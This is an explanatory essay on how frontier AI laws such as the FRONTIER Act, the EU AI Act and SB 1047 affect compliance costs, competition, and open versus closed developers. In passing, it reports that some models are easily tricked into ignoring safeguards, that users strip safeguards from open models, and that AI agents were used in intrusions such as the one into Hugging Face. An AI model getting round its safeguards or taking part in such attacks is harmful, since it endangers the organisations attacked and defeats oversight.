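Nobody has yet published a reliable measurement of what it costs companies to comply with frontier AI rules. The available figures are forecasts, and most concern other kinds of AI system or much broader laws.

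The cost estimates that researchers repeat most often come from the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the AI Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and an overhead of up to 17 percent on development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The EU adopted the Act three years later, so the study could not have tested the final duties for general-purpose models.

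These two figures are of little help for the start-up because they give such different results. Seventeen percent of its $400 million training budget would be $68 million a year, while €400,000 would be about a tenth of one percent of the budget. The percentage might be reasonable for a small company building a medical system, but a developer that triples the number of chips in a training run does not need three times as many auditors.

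The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimated the total investment behind individual general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), then calculated the cost of complying with a draft article of the Act as a percentage of that investment. This method better reflects a frontier developer's economics, but the results are based on a draft and depend on assumptions about how much work each duty requires. For a company with hardly any sales, dividing by investment also makes the burden look smaller than dividing by revenue would.

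In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, Rinehart (2025) used official estimates for California's privacy rules and for the federal rules that implemented Biden's order on AI to warn that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. That total is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws, which apply to a handful of developers. He also asked several large language models to estimate the costs of AI rules. Their figures were often close to the official ones at first but higher for later years, and he concluded that the official projections might be too optimistic.

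*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applied a similar method to the RAISE Act. Language models read the Act and estimated how many hours a developer would need to comply in the first year and each year after that. This method produces a rough forecast with little effort before any company has complied. However, a language model has no access to a developer's payroll, and several models may agree only because they were trained on the same documents. The estimates would be more convincing if someone later checked them against developers' timesheets.

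Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was less worried about the draft code of practice that accompanies the EU's duties. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he expected that big companies would not have much trouble with the provisions on systemic risk, apart from one. This was an expert's judgement about big companies, not a cost estimate.

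Any future estimate would need to separate what the law adds from what developers would have done anyway, and to look beyond current developers. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, criticises the usual method of adding up engineers' estimates of compliance costs, because in industries with high fixed costs it misses the effect on entry and investment. A survey of today's AI developers would have the same weakness, because it would leave out companies that decided not to enter.

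### What happened under the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, required companies to protect personal data and obtain consent for many uses of it, with fines of up to 4 percent of yearly revenue. It is probably the closest precedent for frontier AI rules that economists have studied in detail, because it imposed legal and technical duties on a fast-moving digital industry with very large and very small firms.

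*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that over a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect and that the rate of new entry fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached at least 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as entry overall. This suggests that the law discouraged some apps that people would have wanted, as well as unpopular ones.

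The researchers also surveyed 650 German developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished one. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, the researchers estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 percent in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

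Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) disputed the finding about disappearing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store began to drop more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps and saw no comparable drop. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of revenue on Google Play, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the world's apps.

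This criticism seriously weakens the claim about exit. It weakens the claim about entry less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Entry had already begun to fall before the law took effect. The researchers believe that developers were anticipating the law, but easy ideas for new apps may also have been running out. The researchers had no large group of unaffected apps for comparison, because the GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' data.

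Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites hire to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. They visited more than 27,000 popular sites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the GDPR took effect, sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

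By the end of the year, both changes had faded overall. In advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely, concentration rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent above its old level in December. The rebound is hard to interpret. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old habits once they saw that violations went unpunished. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law.

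More recent research suggests moderate costs for the average firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews one study that found technology firms' profits fell 2.1 percent. In another study it reviews, companies stored 26 percent less data and their production costs rose by at most 0.6 percent. It considers the burden on small firms the more robust finding and recommends keeping the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

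The app study is probably not very relevant to frontier AI. An app developer with a few hundred users may give up over a lawyer's bill of a few thousand dollars, but a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations will not. The GDPR also restricted the access to personal data that many apps sold for advertising, whereas a duty to publish a safety framework does not take away a developer's main source of income.

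The vendor study is more relevant because the small vendors lost business through their customers' decisions as well as their own costs. A website that feared a fine could reduce its risk by choosing a famous supplier. Similarly, a bank that wants to use an AI model may prefer the developer with the longest audit record, even if a start-up's model is just as safe. That would favour incumbents no matter how generously the law treated small firms. An exemption might make the problem worse if customers assumed that nobody had checked the start-up's work.

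### When a weak rule reduces safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal economic model to study how safety rules affect two companies that depend on each other. A generalist creates a general-purpose AI model, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. Each can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version of the economic model, revenue grows with safety.

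For example, suppose revenue is 4 times the product's final level of safety and the two companies split it equally. Each pays the square of the safety it adds, so adding 1 unit costs 1 and adding 2 units costs 4. With no rule, each company adds 1 unit. Final safety is then 2 and revenue is 8, so each company receives 4, spends 1, and makes a profit of 3.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The product is already safer than that, but the generalist now knows that the specialist must reach 1.6 even if the generalist adds nothing. In that case, the specialist has to supply all 1.6 units at a cost of 2.56, and each receives 3.2 of the 6.4 in revenue. The generalist keeps all 3.2, more than it earned before. The specialist keeps only 0.64, but that is better than abandoning the product and earning nothing.

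| Rule | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Generalist must reach 1.2 and specialist 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

In the last row, the rule binds both companies, and both earn more than they would without it. Each had been adding too little safety because it paid the full cost but received only half of the extra revenue. The two minimum levels commit both companies to add more. Laufer and colleagues show that these effects occur in a wide range of cases, including when the companies also choose how well the product performs.

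This result is a reason not to regulate only the people who use or adapt AI models, a policy that might appeal to frontier developers. The American frontier laws avoid this flaw because they place their duties on the developer that trains the model. The model behind the result does not directly represent competition between incumbents and entrants, because its generalist and specialist are partners. It is therefore not evidence that a light tier for small developers makes AI less safe.

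*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) includes two competing firms that adapt the same general-purpose model, but it studies competition policy and computing subsidies, not safety duties. The literature lacks an economic model in which an incumbent and an entrant race to train frontier models under a common safety rule and an accident harms the public.

### Tiers and the price of training

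The best reply to the worry that frontier laws burden entrants is that these laws already put most of their duties on the largest firms, and most entrants could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends duties that are proportionate to risk and within companies' resources. Brundage similarly argues that the EU can reasonably put a somewhat heavier burden on companies developing models with systemic risk, because so few can afford to do so.

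Training costs have risen sharply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that it cost $50,000 to train GPT-2, $2.1 million to train GPT-3 and $41 million to train GPT-4. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion per model. A yearly compliance cost of $20 million would have been more than nine times the cost of training GPT-3 and about half the cost of training GPT-4, but it would be only 2 percent of the cost of training a $1 billion model.

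At those prices, compliance probably doesn't keep most companies out. But any extra cost or delay could stop a company that has nearly raised enough money to enter.

The reply also becomes weaker as technology improves, unless legislators raise the thresholds. If training a model with 10^26 operations costs $100 million now and the cost halves every year, it will be $6.25 million after four years. If a transparency report and the staff to handle incidents cost $1 million a year, even the lightest tier would then add 16 percent to the cost of training a model that was no longer near the frontier.

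Tiers create another problem, because a company that grows can suddenly face much heavier obligations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites evidence that firms in France and Italy cluster around the sizes at which stricter labour laws take effect, and that French firms near such a threshold innovate less. If entering the federal bill's middle tier cost the start-up $5 million a year and it made 50 cents on each dollar of sales, it would need another $10 million in yearly sales to cover that. A developer with a billion dollars from investors would not stop growing to avoid the cost, but a modest, profitable one might delay a product by a few months.

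Lighter duties for entrants can also be unsafe. Trout discusses "judgment-proof" companies, meaning those that could not pay for all the harm they might cause. If an accident would cost the public $50 billion, a company worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so it has less reason to be careful than a company that would have to pay the full amount. Trout also describes AI developers as in an existential race for market share. A start-up with 12 months of money left may be more tempted to skip a test than a rich incumbent. Subsidising the start-up's audits would help it compete without reducing public protection, but taxpayers would bear the cost.

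### Limits on the pace of development

Proposals to pace frontier development would hold developers to a common limit on how fast they train or release more capable models. By September 2026, some people in Washington suspected that the companies asking for rules hoped to slow their rivals. According to amuse, Vice President Vance accepted that AI carried real risks but was uneasy that frontier companies were the ones asking for rules, and a New York Post writer warned of rules that would freeze the field. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, had said a serious framework should reduce the concentration of power.

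Whether a limit on all developers protects the leader depends mostly on what it limits. Suppose a giant trained its model with 10^27 operations, five times as many as a start-up used. Suppose also that, without any limit, the giant would double its training compute every year and the start-up would quadruple its own. The ratio between them would fall from 5 to 2.5 after one year and to 1.25 after two.

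Now suppose a law forbids any developer to more than double its training compute in a year. The giant had no plans to grow faster than that, so it loses nothing. The start-up must slow down. Although the limit is the same for both, the start-up can no longer catch up, and the giant stays five times ahead for as long as the law lasts.

A ceiling at 10^27 operations would have the opposite effect. The giant would have to stop there at once, but the start-up could keep quadrupling its compute and would reach the ceiling in about 14 months. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that a fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap, so the start-up would also spend less to get there than the giant did. A leader that supported such a ceiling would give up much of its advantage.

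A pause on all new training runs above 10^26 would protect the giant most. It could keep selling its 10^27 model while nobody else was allowed to build one. The start-up would be stuck with its existing model, and the efficient laboratory, now at 8 × 10^25, could scale up only slightly before reaching the limit.

A ceiling makes it possible for the start-up to catch up in computing power, but a successful AI company needs other things too, so the start-up might still lag behind. In the meantime, the giant could improve its methods, collect better data from its customers or build products that are hard to leave. The start-up's investors might also lose interest if it could match the leader but never overtake it.

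Limits can also help established firms as a group. Salop and Scheffman point out that when barriers block new competitors, a measure that raises every existing firm's costs can still increase the industry's profits. A limit on training could raise profits while lowering costs. Each company may be spending billions on larger models mainly because it fears that the others will, and if all of them had to stop, they could keep their customers and save the money. Customers would get weaker models than they otherwise would, though perhaps safer ones.

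Mandatory government review could also affect how quickly developers release models. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants it for the most advanced models, according to amuse. A pre-release review that applied only to models more capable than any already on sale would slow the leader and let followers release models comparable to those on sale without waiting. If the review covered every model above a fixed compute threshold, followers would have to wait too, with less money to sustain them during the delay.

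Letting followers catch up may not be safer than protecting a single leader. If five companies reach the ceiling instead of one, thieves have five sets of weights to steal and five companies might make a serious mistake. But protecting a single leader leaves everyone dependent on its judgement and gives it less reason to listen to critics.

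## Open and closed developers

A frontier law can impose quite different costs on two developers of the same size with equally capable models if one of them publishes its weights. Many safety duties assume that a developer still controls its model after release, but developers lose that control once they publish the weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

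### Five duties after release

A closed developer can log requests, look for signs that somebody is preparing a cyberattack and ban the account. An open developer can do this only on its own hosted service. If 100,000 people use that service and a million run copies elsewhere, the developer can monitor only about a tenth of the users. It would probably miss the worst ones, since anybody planning a crime would prefer a private copy.

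The FRONTIER Act, according to the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, would allow provisional emergency orders lasting up to 45 days, with fines of up to $10 million per day of violation. A closed developer can obey an order to withdraw a model by switching it off. An open developer can take down its download page, but copies people have already downloaded will keep running. An order would normally cover modified versions, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act "in concert or participation" with them. A stranger running a copy at home does not clearly belong to any of these groups.

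An order to stop offering a model for 45 days may hurt a closed developer more than an open one. If the closed developer earns $4 million a day from the model, the order costs it $180 million, and its customers lose the model altogether. An open developer would also lose its hosting income, but its customers could move to another company that runs the same weights. The order would therefore protect the public much less if the developer is open.

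**Reporting incidents.** The bill's 72-hour deadline starts when a developer learns enough to believe an incident has happened. An open developer learns less, so it will probably report less. That saves it money but leaves the government less informed, although the public could also send in reports.

The definition of an incident fits open models badly. It includes "unauthorized" modification of weights. If a licence forbids users to remove a model's safeguards, and somebody removes them anyway and posts the result online, a literal reading might require the developer to report each such version it finds. The definition also includes "loss of control", which the bill does not explain. The drafters presumably meant a model that escapes its developer's supervision, not a deliberate release.

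The bill requires large developers to explain how they protect "nonpublic" weights. An open developer's duty therefore ends when it publishes its weights, while a closed developer must guard its weights for years. An open developer that is already training its next model saves less than this suggests, because it still needs most of its security staff.

**Controlling later modification.** A closed developer can refuse to let customers fine-tune its model, or screen the data they use. An open developer can write licence terms but cannot stop anyone from ignoring them. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily. If a law held open developers responsible for modified versions, they would have to ensure before release that dangerous abilities were hard to recover, for example by leaving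 hazardous material out of the training data. This is harder than adding a filter to a service.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open developer, after publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Sees every request | Sees only its own service |
| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can stop offering it, but copies keep running |
| Report incidents | Finds many in its own records | Hears of them from users and the news |
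| Secure the weights | For as long as they stay secret | Only until publication |
| Control modification | Can refuse or screen it | Can only set licence terms |

Identically worded rules can favour either open or closed developers, depending on the duties they impose. Duties to secure weights and report known incidents are easier for open developers to meet. Duties to monitor, correct or control a model after release are easy for a closed developer but may be impossible for an open one, in which case requiring them amounts to banning open release.

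The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this for very large developers. When their independent verification organization (IVO) recommends a correction, they must say how they will respond. A closed developer can change the model that everyone uses, while an open developer can publish a better version and ask people to switch. The IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified is later found to be inadequately controlled. It is protected if it had identified the problem and the developer failed to carry out an adequate correction, but for published weights there may be no adequate correction to recommend. A cautious IVO might therefore demand much more evidence before an open release.

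Still, the bill does not require IVOs to reject open release. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and those benefits could include letting thousands of companies adapt the model.

### How the law treats open models

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights, information about the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that allow only research or require companies with very many users to ask permission. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer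 and colleagues, 2025) notes that charging for a model also disqualifies it.

The exemption saves open developers some paperwork, but it ends when a model has systemic risk. From that point, open and closed developers owe the same safety duties, which are the hardest ones for open developers to meet. This limit is sensible because publishing a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous, whereas published weights do give other companies much of the information they would look for in the documentation.

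California's vetoed SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the final text limited this to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The clause therefore put little burden on open developers, who did not have to shut down copies run by others. They did have to take reasonable care that their models, and derivatives of them, would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and this duty remained a serious reason not to publish weights.

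The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights mainly as a new event to assess. Its definition of "substantial modification" lists releasing a model weight as an example of a significant change in deployment "that necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that sells access to a model in March and publishes its weights in September might need a new transparency report. It is unclear whether publication always counts as a substantial modification, or only when something about the particular model makes an assessment necessary. The bill leaves the criteria to regulations due within 180 days of enactment.

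Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, and gives an example from outside frontier AI. A California law of 2025 required operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but some versions of Linux are run by volunteers and have no central accounts. Legislators revised the bill to exempt providers whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software, but kept the age rules for companies that can carry them out.

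The principle is harder to apply to a frontier model. If nobody has enough control over a dangerous copy to prevent harm, assigning duties by control leaves nobody responsible for preventing it. But the original developer did have control before it published the weights, so a law can reasonably require more of it at that stage.

### A small firm and a very large model

Suppose an eight-person company makes a chatbot for vets. It downloads an open model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, then fine-tunes it on veterinary records with another 10^21. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the computing for the fine-tuning costs $1,000. Is the company now a frontier developer?

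The FRONTIER Act leaves it unclear whether the company that made the vets' chatbot is a frontier developer. The Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" a frontier model, and it counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" towards the model's total. On one reading, the company is covered because it finished training a model that took 2.00001 × 10^26 operations in all. On the other, only the company's own 10^21 operations count, and they are far below the threshold.

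The sponsors' statements do not settle which reading is right. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan counts "any subsequent substantial modification" and omits the phrase about what the developer applies, which slightly favours the broader reading. In the press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, however, Representative Franklin says that the bill ties coverage to substantial spending on AI research. That would clearly spare this company, but the bill's lowest tier has no spending test.

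The bill also mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification" when it explains how to count computation. Its definition of substantial modification concerns how a company deploys a model, and publishing weights or adding a feature may require no training. The bill sets no minimum for fine-tuning, though one could argue from the word "other" that only substantial fine-tuning counts.

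If the broader reading is right, the company would be in the lowest tier. A transparency report on a chatbot for vets might take a day to write. The larger risk is a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report the company did not know it owed. If it made separate versions for 20 clinics, it might need 20 reports. It also might not know how much computation the original developer used, and then it could not check whether the law applied.

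The other two laws are clearer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, that would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or 67,000 times what the company used. If a company cannot find out the original total for a model with systemic risk, it can use a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold instead.

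| Rule | When a fine-tuner takes on a model developer's duties | The vets' chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Above a third of the original compute | No new duties as a model provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | At least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Original developer keeps its duty of care for derivatives |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No separate line | Unclear |

A clear threshold can also leave out people who remove a model's safeguards. Doing so can take very little computation, far below the European and Californian thresholds, so the frontier duties would not apply to them. Other laws, including criminal law, still would.

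If Congress fixed the ambiguity by counting only each developer's own computation, a rich company could download a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, add 9 × 10^25 of its own and have no federal duties. This would be true even if the result were the most capable model in the world. The European rule would treat that company as a provider, because it added 45 percent. A threshold set as a fraction of the original compute therefore seems better, perhaps with a fixed amount as an alternative trigger for work on very large models.

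### Why an openness rule can help both sides, or only one

Qiu and colleagues use game theory to study a regulator that penalises models below a certain level of openness. The players are a generalist and a specialist, as in Laufer's model of weak safety rules. Openness ranges from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything is public without restrictions).

The regulator announces the openness threshold and the penalty for falling short. The two companies, a generalist and a specialist, then bargain over how to split the revenue from closed access. The generalist chooses how open to make its model, and then the specialist decides how much to improve it. Openness makes improvement cheaper for the specialist, but the specialist pays more of the cost of running the model. The generalist saves on running costs and gains some reputation, but it loses income from access and has to spend more on documentation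 and safety, especially if the model is powerful.

If the starting performance is *b*, openness is *w*, the generalist's share of closed revenue is *d* and the running cost per unit of performance is *c*, the specialist's best choice is to raise performance to

*b* + *w* × (1 − *d* × (1 − *w*) − *c* × *w*) ÷ 2

In one example, a weak model starts with a performance of 0.1, and *c* is 0.05. With no rule, the generalist keeps the model almost entirely closed, and the specialist barely improves it. Under a rule that sets the openness threshold at 0.6 and the penalty at 0.05, the generalist gets 97 percent of closed revenue but opens the model to 0.6. The formula then gives a final performance of 0.27, and both companies are better off than with no rule.

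They could not have made this deal without the rule. Once the generalist had secured 97 percent, it could have kept the model closed and made a profit of 0.092 instead of 0.058. The specialist would have foreseen this and refused. The penalty reduces the profit from staying closed to 0.042, so the specialist can believe the generalist's promise to open the model.

For a strong model, starting at 1, the specialist may gain but the generalist loses. The last two rows below use the same equations, with closed revenue split equally and *c* set to 0.01.

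| Starting performance | Openness | Final performance | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.058 | 0.109 |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The reason is that the formula caps the specialist's contribution at half a unit of performance. That can multiply the value of a model that starts at 0.1, but it adds at most 10 percent to one that starts at 5. A generalist with a strong model also has much more access revenue to lose and would pay more to open the model safely. In the last row, the specialist gains 0.06 and the generalist loses 0.13, so their combined profit falls. In practice, the companies would bargain over a new split, which would change these figures, but Qiu and colleagues also find cases where stricter openness rules help the specialist at the generalist's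 expense.

A badly designed rule can hurt both. If the penalty is too low for the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and treats the penalty as a business expense. If the penalty and threshold are both too high, the generalist may not release the model at all.

This is useful for thinking about an exemption such as Europe's, which rewards openness by removing other duties. But the model assumes that openness and performance are generally good, and it leaves out both competition between generalists and the harm a dangerous AI model could do to the public. It can show how an openness rule divides profits, but not whether a government should encourage anyone to publish a frontier model.

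### Two complaints about favouritism

Supporters of open models complain that safety rules serve the commercial interests of closed companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, makes a version of this argument in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people at the closed companies believe their own warnings, but that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports an Anthropic executive's claim that open models carry "more risk by definition", and these models also take customers from Anthropic.

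Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. According to Slater, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in the summer of 2026 asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run those models, and Microsoft rents out computers. Independent evidence should count for more than either side's arguments, though having an interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

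The opposite complaint is that exemptions let open developers save money by putting the public at risk. A closed developer pays staff to watch for misuse. If an open developer does not have to, it can offer a cheaper product while other people bear the consequences. An open developer also cannot correct a mistake after publication, so a government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late.

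Part of the disagreement is about marginal risk, meaning the extra danger from releasing a model compared with what people could already do. A model that repeats instructions a would-be criminal could find in a library adds little risk, but one that also corrects his mistakes may add a lot. The comparison should also include the misuse of closed models and the benefits of open models to people defending themselves.

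The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and says that government restriction of open models is currently the greater danger. This is plausible for a small model that resembles dozens already online, but much less convincing for the first open model with a seriously dangerous ability, because nobody can withdraw that model if the optimistic view proves wrong.

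Marginal risk can also mislead when developers apply it one release at a time. If ten successive models each raise the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.2 percentage points, every developer can truthfully say its own model added little, even though together they added 2 points.

The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. It excludes risk from information already publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's open model. But another clause counts help with weapons only if the assistance "is not publicly available", and help from a downloadable model arguably is. A developer whose model matched an open Chinese one could argue that its model's help doesn't count under that clause, though relying on this argument would probably be risky.

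### What the lag means for safety

The value of restricting open models depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Qiu and colleagues collected scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. In their data, the first open model to beat GPT-4 was Llama 3.1, which came out 16 months after it, in July 2024. DeepSeek v3 came out only six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost equalled its score.

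More recent estimates also put the gap at a matter of months. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware cites a September report by Mozilla, which supports open software, that put the general gap at just over four months. These studies measure different things, so they do not prove that the gap is steadily shrinking, but they suggest that a rule based on a gap of several years would be badly out of date.

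Suppose that in January a closed developer releases a model that can find serious flaws in hospital software. The developer bans suspicious users and gives security researchers early access. If an open model reaches the same level between May and August, the restrictions will have given hospitals four to seven months to fix the flaws, which is valuable only if they use the time.

The length of the lag may also depend on how well closed companies protect their models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models depends on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, better protection against distillation could lengthen the lag without any rule on open release. The committees had an obvious interest in describing Chinese progress this way, but capabilities can be extracted through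 distillation.

Evidence on misuse is thinner, partly because nobody can watch what people do with private copies. The committees warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, fairly calls this part of the report a bit "handwavy", since any AI system might have hidden flaws. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says independent testing found Chinese models much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. This matters more for a business with a public chatbot than for a determined criminal, who could remove the safeguards anyway.

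Closed models have also been used in attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic could see the attack and ban the accounts, which an open developer could not have done. In the summer of 2026, agents built on OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. A technology executive quoted by Cybernews said that Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier ones. These cases suggest that closed developers can stop some misuse, but also that closed models can still do harm and open ones can help defenders.

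### Customers, researchers and sellers

Start-ups that build on other people's models have much to lose from a rule that discourages open release. Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Airbnb told the House committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies in the investigation used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

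The savings can be large. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, a company paying $300,000 a year for a closed model could do the same work for $10,000. If it still needed the closed model for a fifth of its work, it would pay $68,000. The House report did not calculate the cost to companies of running the models on their own computers, so firms that do this may save less. Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European bank, nonetheless cut its coding costs by 90 percent after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models.

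If a duty stopped American developers from publishing weights, some of these customers would use more Chinese models rather than return to American closed ones, unless the government restricted Chinese models as well. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Uren adds that such figures miss companies running models privately. The House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, and they also support an American open-weight programme.

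A safety rule that led developers to withhold model weights would make some safety research harder. With the weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, change one part and repeat an experiment years later. Money cannot easily replace that access. Researchers studying a closed model depend on whatever access the developer offers, and the developer may retire the version they studied.

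Users abroad benefit from open models when they want to keep data at home or avoid depending on a few foreign companies. Canada's national AI strategy supports open-source AI for such reasons, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Poorer countries may depend on these models even more.

Rules that remove cheap open competitors would benefit closed developers, whatever their reasons for supporting the rules. The same rules would hurt firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, which sell access to models that others have published and would lose much of what they sell. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition among these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which is good for customers but leaves the hosts little profit.

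Closed developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute proposes requiring them, in return, to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would give start-ups and hosts a more reliable supply of American models, and the evaluations would take place while the developer could still decide not to publish. But a closed developer would have a strong incentive to offer its least competitive model, and an evaluator would have to resist pressure to approve a release that the law required.

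## Countries with and without computing power

Publishing a model's weights helps people abroad only if they have computers to run it on, and most countries host few of the chips that large models need. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) covers nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the world market. These companies had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 132 of the regions, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. Only 24 countries had accelerators suited to training, so roughly 170 had none of these from the nine companies.

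The count treats a region with a few hundred chips like one with a hundred thousand, and it leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use. Measures of capacity make the gap look wider. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the AI clusters it knew of, and China had 15 percent. But it estimated that its list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and it may have missed more in countries where owners are secretive.

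### Hosting, owning and supplying

Hawkins and colleagues ask how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own it, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. The answers can involve different countries. For example, an American cloud company may own a data centre in Malaysia that is full of Nvidia chips. Malaysia can tax the building, inspect it and cut off its electricity, but the American owner decides who rents the machines, and the American government can decide whether new chips arrive when the old ones wear out.

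Ownership is concentrated too. American companies provide 75 percent of the world's cloud services, according to The Republic of Agora (2025), though this figure covers all cloud computing, not only AI. Governments that dislike depending on them can buy "sovereign AI" packages, often from the same companies. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that packages from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can increase a country's control over its data and computers, but often change the form of its dependence without ending it.

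### How one country's rules reach another

Export licences affect what a country can buy. If a government refuses to license the export of a chip that nobody else can match, the buyer may be left with worse chips or none.

The EU AI Act covers models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a developer in Nairobi that wants European customers must follow it. An identical Kenyan law would probably have less influence on foreign developers because Kenya's market is smaller. If a foreign developer earns a profit of $200 million a year in the EU and $2 million in Kenya, and both require a $5 million audit, it will probably pay for the audit to stay in the EU but leave Kenya.

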